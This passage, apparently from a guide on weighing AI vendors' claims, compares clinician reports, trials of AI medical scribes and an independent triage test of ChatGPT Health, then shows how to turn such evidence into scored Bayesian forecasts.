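Like a demonstration, a doctor's account of using a product shows that something happened at least once. Its main value is that doctors run into failures that nobody thought to test for. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, for example, reports that family doctors sometimes forgot to switch the scribe on and that the summaries often missed non-verbal cues. A test that starts from a finished audio recording can't reveal either problem. At a policy meeting described in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a participant told of a physician who declined to see a patient because the patient did not want a scribe in the room, which an accuracy test would also miss. Similarly, the oncologists who said they had learned nothing new from Watson identified a weakness that studies of agreement could not measure.

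A report is much stronger if it includes details that someone else can check, such as the version, the recording and the faulty note. It also helps to confirm that the doctor is real. Raza and Spithoff mention that the Investigative Journalism Foundation caught one of Ontario's approved vendors using testimonials from doctors who did not exist.

Clinicians' reports are poor evidence of how often something happens, because the people who speak up aren't typical. Enthusiasts volunteer for pilots, so a vendor's pilot survey is likely to be too favorable. A collection of complaints will be too unfavorable, because people who had very bad experiences write about them. The many doctors who find a scribe moderately useful have little reason to say anything.

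Surveys before and after a pilot collect many reports, but they have some of the same problems. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. At Mass General Brigham, it fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days, according to JUCM. Neither comparison had a control group. People often join a pilot when their workload is at its worst, and some of them would have felt better a month later even without the scribe.

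Novelty could also explain part of the drop, since almost any new tool feels good for a month. The Mass General Brigham results count somewhat against this, because burnout was still down after 84 days, from 52.6% to 30.7%. But the starting figures for the earlier and later surveys differ, which suggests that different people answered each time. Clinicians who had given up on the scribe may have skipped the later survey.

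### The randomized trials of AI scribes

Randomized trials deal with some of these problems by deciding at random who gets the scribe, or who gets it first. Researchers can also compare clinicians' reports with the records system's log of how long they spent writing.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), starting in November 2024, in which 238 physicians used Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe. In a 24-week trial in Wisconsin, all 66 practitioners eventually got a scribe from Abridge, in three groups that started at different times. The investigators describe the Wisconsin trial in Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, and Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives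 the main figures.

| Trial and product | What clinicians reported | What the system logged |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Task load lower by 32 points out of 400, exhaustion by 0.23 out of 4 | 9.5% less time writing notes |
| UCLA, DAX Copilot | Task load lower by 40 points, exhaustion by 0.32 | 1.7% less time, which could easily be chance |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | Exhaustion and detachment lower by 0.44 on a 5-point scale | 22 minutes less per day on notes |

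At UCLA, physicians who used DAX Copilot reported at least as much relief as those who used Nabla, although the DAX Copilot users saved hardly any time according to the log. Their improvements in task load and exhaustion were statistically significant, while those of the Nabla users narrowly missed significance. On a third survey, which covered burnout and working conditions, both groups improved significantly and by about the same amount. A hospital might have preferred DAX Copilot if it had only the surveys, but would have chosen Nabla if it had only the logs. The trial is too small to be much help in judging which product is better, since even the difference in logged time was barely significant.

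In the Wisconsin trial, the gap between perceived and logged time was clearest for work outside normal hours. Ten participants gave interviews after the trial and, in Afshar and Baumann's summary, described such work as "rare" once they had the scribe. Logged after-hours work was 30 minutes a day lower, but without the top 3% of observations the saving was 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant. The saving on notes was more robust, at 20 minutes after a similar check.

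A much larger study, published in JAMA in April 2026, points the same way. It compared about 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes with about 6,770 who did not, at five US academic institutions, but it was not randomized. The adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3), according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) reports that their after-hours time in the records system did not change significantly.

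The study in general practice used a third method, in which observers timed the doctors. The doctors spent 42.7 seconds less on documentation per visit. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that is about 14 minutes, very close to the JAMA figure.

### Advertised savings and measured savings

TechTarget contrasts the JAMA result with claims that scribes save about an hour a day. The measured average was roughly a quarter of that. Primary care clinicians saved more, about 27 minutes, and savings were also higher among people who used the scribe more. A few heavy users may save an hour, and they are the people most likely to appear in a customer story.

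Nabla's own announcement, *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025), was more careful. It gives the 9.5% correctly and calls the survey improvements "potential". But it leaves out the confidence interval (1.8% to 17.2%), the physicians' reports that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors, and the fact that physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits.

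That last omitted detail is in Nabla's favor. If the whole saving came from the visits where physicians used the scribe, and their other notes took as long as before, the saving in those visits was about 9.5 / 29.5, or 32%. A hospital where doctors used it for every suitable visit might therefore save more than 9.5%, but probably not the full 32%, because physicians presumably chose the visits where the scribe helped most. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports an even larger reduction, 69%, in simulated visits. These figures come from different products, but a buyer should expect a smaller saving in normal work than in a simulation.

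Independent writers can exaggerate more than the vendor. Shroff (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes*, reported the JAMA result in a headline as 16 minutes "per encounter". At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would save more than five hours.

### Why clinicians may be right anyway

The clinicians could still be right, despite the logs. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the JAMA study, said the modest time savings were unlikely to account fully for the fall in burnout seen in earlier research, according to Mass General Brigham. The Wisconsin interviews suggest an explanation. Participants described a lower mental load and more attention for the patient, neither of which logs measure. For example, correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing from memory for the same amount of time.

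Part of the effect may still come from doctors' expectations, because they know whether they are using a scribe. Randomization does not solve that or make the participants typical. The UCLA team recruited through department emails and referrals from managers, and the Wisconsin team accepted only people who were willing to use scribes. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed the research and found lower exhaustion and burnout with scribes, but only among volunteers who adopted early, and follow-up rarely lasted more than three months.

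A hospital that wants its doctors to be less exhausted can therefore take the surveys from the randomized trials seriously, but discount them moderately. If it is buying an AI scribe to fit in more appointments, it should base its plans on the logs. AI scribes can also save money in ways that neither measure captures. After the Wisconsin trial, the number of clinicians there who used remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and the cost fell by $4.4 million.

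The Wisconsin team also compared the scribe's notes with human ones, which was not done in Ontario. Professional coders checked 6,110 notes, about half of them written with the scribe, to see how well each note supported the diagnosis on the bill. The scribe's notes scored 6.87 out of 10 and the human ones 5.94. A note can support the bill and still misreport what the patient said, so the Ontario errors still matter, but the scores make it less likely that scribes produce worse notes overall. Afshar and Baumann warn that any such result may not last, because vendors update these tools without notice. A hospital has no guarantee that the scribe works in week 15 as it did in week 2.

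### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes how they gave it 60 written cases in 16 versions each, for 960 responses in total. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care such as poor insurance, and whether someone had played the symptoms down or raised a false alarm. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Three physicians had decided the right answers.

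In the result that made headlines, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. The 64 responses came from only four cases, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Sixteen versions of the same asthma attack are much weaker evidence than 16 different emergencies would be.

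Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the chatbot on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend on which illnesses the researchers chose to write about, so neither is the rate among real emergencies. It is more useful to know that the chatbot recognized the obvious emergencies but did badly when the danger lay in how the illness might develop.

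Another of their findings deserved more attention. When a case described a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions without lab results, but in none of the 16 with normal lab results added. Normal lab results do not make such a patient safer. This finding also doesn't depend on how answers are graded, because it only records whether the banner appeared.

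### OpenAI's reply and the replication

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked the chatbot for one of four letters, an explanation and a confidence score. They told it to use only the information in the message and to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question first. They wanted answers they could grade without ambiguity. They acknowledged that this format ruled out the hedged advice a chatbot might otherwise give, but they did not try other prompts.

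OpenAI's spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Medical Economics reported that the company also argued it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. That is a fair description of how the test differs from real use, but the claim that the product does better in conversation, like any vendor claim, needs a measurement to support it. In the Oxford experiment, people who talked to chatbots did worse than the chatbots alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite that experiment to suggest that real users would fare worse than the 52% in their own study, but this is also a guess.

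Researchers in Australia then tested how much the format mattered (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). They ran the neutral version of each of the 60 cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the original prompt and three variations. The table covers the four emergency cases behind the 52%.

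| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The same models on the same four cases produced rates from 17% to 50%. Much of the difference came from the grading, because two AI judges had to convert each free-text answer into a letter. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. The judges often graded this as "within 24 to 48 hours", which counts as a miss. A physician who reviewed a sample of the responses considered that advice safe.

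These results support OpenAI less than they may seem to. If the letter format had caused the failures, free text should have reduced them, but on these four cases it increased them. The results also don't refute the Mount Sinai figure, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health. In the Mount Sinai data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four neutral versions (25%), which is the fairest figure to compare with the other models' 17%.

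The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department at once. Ramaswamy's team had pointed to signs that the patient's breathing was starting to fail. One reviewer can't overrule three, but most of the 52% depends on this judgment. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's rate falls to 5 of 32, or 16%.

Critics' work needs checking too, and Fraile Navarro's team corrected its own. Its first version used 17 cases written with the help of AI. In the asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, and in every run when they answered freely. The team concluded that format, "not model capability", drove the failures and that natural conversation fixed them. When it repeated the work with Mount Sinai's cases, the models did slightly worse overall in free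 text, at 79% correct against 82%. The team withdrew the general claim and changed the title, so anyone who had quoted the first version to dismiss the Mount Sinai study would have had to withdraw that argument too.

Researchers have since run similar tests on newer models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses to respiratory questions, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The questions differ from Mount Sinai's, so the drop from 52% to 8% does not measure progress, but it is a good reason not to quote 52% as the error rate of chatbots in general. A test in which the chatbot can ask questions and receives scripted answers would settle the argument with OpenAI, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues call it the most important missing experiment.

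### What each source is good for

The last column of the table is a rough judgment based on the cases above.

| Source | Good for | Usual bias | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government audit | How a buyer chose, and which documents vendors failed to supply | Looks for faults and seldom counts benefits | Error counts may be old on publication; criticism of the rules lasts until the rules change |
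| One clinician's report | Failures that nobody thought to test for | Very good and very bad experiences are the likeliest to reach the public | It remains proof that the failure happened, but the next version may fix it |
| Survey of clinicians | Exhaustion, mental load, and whether staff want to keep the tool | Volunteers, novelty and expectation; unreliable on time saved | Within months, as novelty fades |
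| Randomized trial with logged time | Time saved in daily work | Volunteers again; misses effort and the quality of the notes | A year or two, or sooner if the vendor changes the product a lot |
| Independent test of a model | Particular weaknesses, and comparisons of products on the same cases | Hard cases, a single prompt format, and more publicity for failures | Error rates expire with the next model, often within months; lessons about the format last longer |

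## Combine the evidence into a forecast

A buyer may now have a vendor's announcement, an accuracy figure adjusted downward, a rough rate of adoption and perhaps a trial. Bayes' rule combines these into one probability that the claim is true. The buyer starts with a prior, which is the probability before the new evidence, and then estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

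The arithmetic is easier in odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives a probability again.

### An announcement and then a trial

The inputs in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose 20% of AI tools of a given kind improve patients' outcomes when hospitals use them, and vendors announce a benefit for 90% of the tools that do and 60% of the tools that don't. An announcement is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely for a tool that improves outcomes as for one that doesn't. It raises the odds that the tool improves outcomes from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability from 20% to 27%.

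A randomized trial then finds a benefit. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit (its power) and a 5% chance of a false positive. A positive result is therefore 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely if the benefit is real than if it isn't. This raises the odds that the benefit is real to 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

| | Tools that help | Tools that don't | Share that help |
|---|---|---|---|
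| All tools | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Vendor announces a benefit | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Vendor announces a benefit and the trial is positive | 144 | 24 | 86% |

The announcement adds 7 points to the probability and the trial adds 58. With these inputs, a buyer would learn more from the vendor's silence than from its announcement. Vendors make no announcement for 10% of the tools that help and 40% of those that don't, so silence multiplies the odds by 0.25 and lowers the probability to 6%. If a brochure describes faster reading at length and never mentions patients' health, the vendor may know that the tool doesn't improve it, or its lawyers may just be cautious about health claims.

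### Which inputs matter most

| What changes | After the announcement | After a positive trial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 86% |
| The prior is 5% | 7% | 56% |
| The prior is 50% | 60% | 96% |
| Vendors announce a benefit 90% of the time whether or not it exists | 20% | 80% |
| Vendors announce a benefit for only 30% of the tools that have none | 43% | 92% |
| The trial has 40% power | 27% | 75% |
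| The trial has a 20% false-positive rate | 27% | 60% |

Depending on the vendor's honesty, the estimate ranges from 20% to 43% before the trial, but only from 80% to 92% after a sound one. A buyer who has a sound trial therefore has little need to settle how honest the vendor is.

If a company measures five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and reports whichever one improves, a useless tool has a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of producing a "positive" trial. The buyer can check the trial's registration to see which outcome the researchers named in advance.

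The weight of a disappointing trial also depends on its power. If a trial with 80% power finds no benefit, the odds fall to about a fifth of what they were (0.20/0.95), and a probability of 27% drops to 7%. If the trial had only 30% power, the buyer learns very little, because 27% drops only to 22%.

Each ratio should reflect only what the new evidence adds to the evidence already counted. Ten press releases from the same vendor, each given a ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability from 20% to 94%, higher than a randomized trial did. The later nine repeat the first, so they should barely change the probability. If a press release reports the trial, the buyer should count only the trial.

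### Three ways to treat a company's word

The 60% in the example, the rate at which vendors announce benefits that don't exist, is a judgment about how far to trust companies. People have argued most about how far to trust the firms that build general-purpose AI, and in that debate forecasters wrote down predictions that others could check later.

Some people give no weight to claims from a source that has misled them before. They argue that nobody knows how much a dishonest forecaster inflated a number, so it can't be corrected and is no use even as a starting point. They also regard a product launch as advertising for customers and investors. In the arithmetic above, giving a claim no weight means using a ratio of 1, which leaves the estimate at 20%. People who distrust a company often go further without noticing and treat the claim as false.

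A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article about how soon AI might match human abilities in general, took a milder view. The commenter called AI chief executives' statements "a weak data point" and preferred outside experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. In one survey, the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that AI would match general human abilities by 2081.

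Others treat company claims as noisy but informative. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes the clearest case for this. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Seven months later he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held for many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the code the company was adding to its products and systems. It concluded that readers shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, but it still believed precise claims in the technical documents Anthropic publishes with its models, because more people and procedures help prevent false statements there.

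The third view gives company insiders extra weight because they work with systthat outsiders will not see for months. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related point in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reporting that when outside evaluators measured how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, their answer was consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying.

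### How the forecasts turned out

Todd's (2026) tally in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* is the evidence that most favors the insiders. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders overestimated it slightly. Anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

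Some of the forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Other collections of forecasts have a more mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey about a single year, and most of the median forecasts were close. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress. They found that progress on the measurable parts was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised that estimate to 75%.

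| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's own, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| The same test, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skill, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
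| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |

These results count against the advice to ignore company leaders and listen to superforecasters instead. But they are weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests, because a single fact, AI's quick improvement in 2025 and 2026, determined most of the answers. Anyone who leaned toward fast progress would have looked wise on nearly every question, but would have looked gullible if progress had been slow.

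When a chief executive predicts what the whole field will achieve, another company can make the prediction come true even if the executive's own company falls behind. A vendor's claim about a particular product depends on that product. Babylon Health's customers found this out when other companies' models passed the medical exams and Babylon collapsed.

### When a company claims too little

Insiders can also understate what their AI can do. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks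 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A company gains from a high figure in a brochure, but a high figure in a risk report may bring questions from regulators. So the reader should work out whether the company had reason to overstate or understate a number before adjusting it down or up. A hospital vendor has the same mixed motives and may overstate its product's accuracy to buyers while understating how often staff will need to correct the output.

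METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but this estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information, and METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's word that this evidence exists deserves some weight, but other researchers still cannot check the evidence itself.

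When insiders grade their own forecasts, the wording of the forecast matters as much as their access to information. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern" on schedule, by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI released figures showing that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Both statements can be true because "can carry out" sets no success rate, but that also means an outsider who had bet against the intern in 2025 would have had no agreed way to settle the bet.

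### Claude Mythos, a claim that was partly right

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organizations should have it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that critics, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, called this a marketing stunt. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had presented the model as a major event, later gave even odds that people had exaggerated its abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

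A single probability that a claim is overstated can hide useful differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the two skills separately. For exploiting a known flaw, it used about fifteen tests and estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found an improvement over earlier models.

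The evidence on finding flaws looks even more dramatic, but it doesn't separate the model's ability from the effort spent searching. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organizations were also searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already examined with several AI scanners.

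Dismissing Anthropic's announcement would have meant missing a large and real advance in exploitation, but a reader who accepted all of it would have credited the model with an increase that may have come mostly from spending. Hospitals can make the same error in attribution whenever they judge a vendor's software by the results of a customer that added staff in the same month. Neither result shows how much real attacks would change, a doubt that security practitioners raised in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). One of them, Isaac Evans, still called the model "a real technical advance."

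On this record, it works best to treat company claims as noisy but informative, and to weight them according to the kind of statement. A precise figure in a technical document should get a likelihood ratio well above 1, and an offhand remark by the chief executive should get one only slightly above 1. A claim should get no weight only when the vendor has misled buyers about the same kind of figure before and won't release the counts behind the new one.

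### A lighter discount for tests, a heavier one for use and benefit

Many of these cases suggest, as a rule of thumb, discounting claims about test performance lightly and claims about routine use and benefit more heavily. Microsoft's diagnostic system scored almost the same in its second test as in its first. However, the English chest-imaging program ran more than a year late, and in LungIMPACT faster reports did not lead to faster diagnosis.

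Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to expect this pattern. They think AI will keep improving quickly, but its effects will come more slowly because people and organizations take longer to change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Vendors' tests nearly always have checkable answers.

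Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that benchmarks suggest AI can complete with the length it completed 80% of the time in employees' daily work. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from employees giving AI tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Outsiders made the inflated estimates by extrapolating from benchmarks, and the companies published the data that contradicted them.

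AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps a public list of prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five. The one success was about a test, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures were about work: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This fits the rule, but five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish a success rate. The 95% interval for one success in five runs from about 1% to 72%.

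The rule can fail in several ways. A test figure can need a very heavy discount if the test is wrong for the purpose, as when late predictions inflated the score of Epic's first sepsis model. Use can also arrive faster than expected. Todd's figures for revenue and for work done with AI help, which both measure use, beat the forecasts. General chatbots need no integration with a hospital's records, so a heavy discount based on chest X-ray software would be wrong for them. The obstacles can also shrink. Kapoor and colleagues treat slow clinical trials as something to fix, and assuming that trials will stay as slow as they are today is itself a prediction.

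For routine use, it is often better to discount a company's claim by predicting a later date than by lowering the chance of eventual use. Most of the English trusts did start using the software, but late, so a forecaster who had cut the chance of eventual use to a third would have been badly wrong, while one who had doubled the schedule would have been much closer. Todd's reading of "six months" as six to 18 is this kind of discount. Forecasts of benefit are different, because a tool that doesn't change treatment won't start helping patients if the hospital waits another year.

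### A forecast for twelve hospitals

The following example is invented. In January 2027, a vendor and a group of 12 hospitals announce that they will use AI to predict which patients will develop a blood clot during their stay, so doctors can give them preventive drugs. The vendor reports an AUROC of 0.85 and promises that the software will be "live across the group within a year" and that patients will have fewer clots. The hospitals have funding for the software but have not signed a contract.

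The forecaster turns this into three questions.

- Performance elsewhere: will the model reach an AUROC of at least 0.78 in a silent test at two of the hospitals?
- Use within 18 months: by July 2028, will doctors at six or more of the 12 hospitals see its scores for most new patients?
- Benefit: where doctors use it, will fewer patients get clots than otherwise would have, with no rise in serious bleeding?

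To reach 0.78, the model has to keep 80% of its reported above-chance accuracy (0.28/0.35). Three of Epic's six models kept that much, which suggests a 50% chance that this one will. The vendor plans to retrain the model on local patients, so the forecaster raises the chance to 60%.

England is the closest match for predicting whether hospitals will use the model. There, 36% of the funded trusts were live after 17 months, while this program needs half its hospitals live after 18. The forecaster gives the program a 40% chance of reaching that target if the model passes the silent test. The chance is still 10% if the model fails, because hospitals sometimes continue with a disappointing product after spending a year on it.

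The forecast for benefit starts from the 27% in the earlier example, which combined a 20% prior with the vendor's announcement. A model that can't pick out the right patients has little chance of helping them, so the forecaster puts the chance of benefit at 40% if the model passes the test and 5% if it fails. Weighted by the chance of passing, these average 26%, close enough to the original 27%. The forecaster goes no higher than 40% because doctors may already be giving the drugs to most of the patients the model flags.

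The table follows 1,000 imaginary programs like this one.

| Silent test | Programs | In use after 18 months | In use and patients benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 600 | 240 | 96 |
| Fails | 400 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 98 |

The forecast is 60% for performance elsewhere, 28% for use within 18 months, and about 10% for being in use by then and helping patients.

Multiplying those three numbers would be a mistake. The product is under 2%, but all three things happen in 96 of the 1,000 programs, or almost 10%. The 28% already allows for models that fail the test, and the 10% already allows for programs that never start, so multiplying would count the same failures several times. Only probabilities that assume the earlier steps went well can be multiplied, which here are 60%, 40% and 40%. Forecasters who break a plan into many steps can easily make this mistake. Ten steps at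 80% each come to 11%, but a hospital that has managed the first five is probably well run and has better than an 80% chance at the sixth.

The deadline has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose the hospitals had 30 months, and the chance of use rose to 75% after a pass and 15% after a failure. The overall chance of use would then rise from 28% to 51%, and the chance of benefit from 10% to 18%, without any change in the software.

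The forecast should also change as results arrive. If the model passes the silent test, the chance of use by the deadline becomes 40% and the chance of use with benefit becomes 16%. If it fails, the chance of use with benefit falls to 0.5%. Suppose it passes and half the hospitals switch it on, in random order so that researchers can compare them. A positive result from a trial with 80% power would raise the chance of benefit from 40% to 91%. If the trial found no benefit, the chance would drop to 12%.

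A forecast can be scored only if it is about something people will observe. They can't observe benefit directly, only the result of a trial, which misses some real benefits and occasionally shows false ones. The forecaster therefore records the chance that the program is in use and its trial is positive, which is about 9%.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

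Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose the clot model passes its silent test, but only four hospitals are using it by July 2028 and the trial never takes place. The table compares the forecaster with someone who believed the vendor's claims and someone who believed none of them.

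| Question | Outcome | Forecaster | Believer | Cynic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the silent test | Yes | 60% | 95% | 10% |
| In use at six hospitals within 18 months | No | 28% | 95% | 5% |
| In use with a positive trial | No | 9% | 95% | 2% |
| Brier score | | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The cynic was right on two of the three questions but still scored slightly worse than a forecaster who answered 50% each time, because the scoring rule penalizes confident errors heavily. But three linked questions about one program are too few to rank anyone.

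The same method works on executives' remarks once someone has turned them into probabilities. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months." Redwood read this as about a 65% chance within six months and judged that it hadn't happened, which gives a score of 0.42, where lower is better. A skeptic who had said 30% would have scored 0.09. Redwood also expected AI to reach 90% after nine to 15 months, so the skeptic should not have concluded that it would never happen.

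### What to write down

A forecaster has to record each claim before its outcome is known. The record should include the date, the vendor's exact words, which of the four kinds of claim it is, the forecaster's own probability that it will prove true, and the observation and deadline that will settle it. It also helps to note where the claim appeared, since claims in technical papers and conference speeches may turn out to deserve different levels of trust. Critics' predictions should go in the same file.

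The forecaster should log every claim that meets a simple test, such as every claim about a product offered to the hospital that year. AI Forecast Ledger logs the most attention-grabbing predictions, so a buyer who relied on it would learn to discount ordinary claims too much.

It is best to wait until a forecast's deadline before drawing lessons from it. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a human would need, AI could complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. The median guess was 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. By early March, Cotra (2026) had decided in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was much too low, since a new model had already reached about 12 hours. Saying so in public was reasonable, and few forecasters do it. But the 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from about 5 to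 66 hours. It contained Cotra's whole range, so the estimate couldn't show that the forecast was wrong. The deadline may not bring a clear answer either. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### Revising the discount

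Scores measure how well someone forecast, but the forecaster also needs to know which way to adjust. The simplest check is to group forecasts that had about the same probability and compare the expected number of successes with the actual number. Suppose a hospital's buyer gave each of 20 products a 30% chance of routine use within 18 months, and so expected six to succeed. If 30% was right, eight or more would succeed 23% of the time, so eight successes would be no reason to change anything. The chance of 11 or more would be under 2%, so if 11 succeeded, the buyer had probably discounted the companies' claims too heavily.

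The buyer should still move only part of the way from 30% to the observed 55%, because 20 products are a small sample and may all have come from one good year. One way to do this is to treat the old estimate as if it came from a certain number of past cases. If the buyer thinks the 30% is worth about 20 cases, six of them successes, then adding the 11 successes among the 20 products gives a new estimate of (6 + 11)/(20 + 20), or 43%. A buyer whose 30% came from a larger and closer reference class would count it as more cases and move less.

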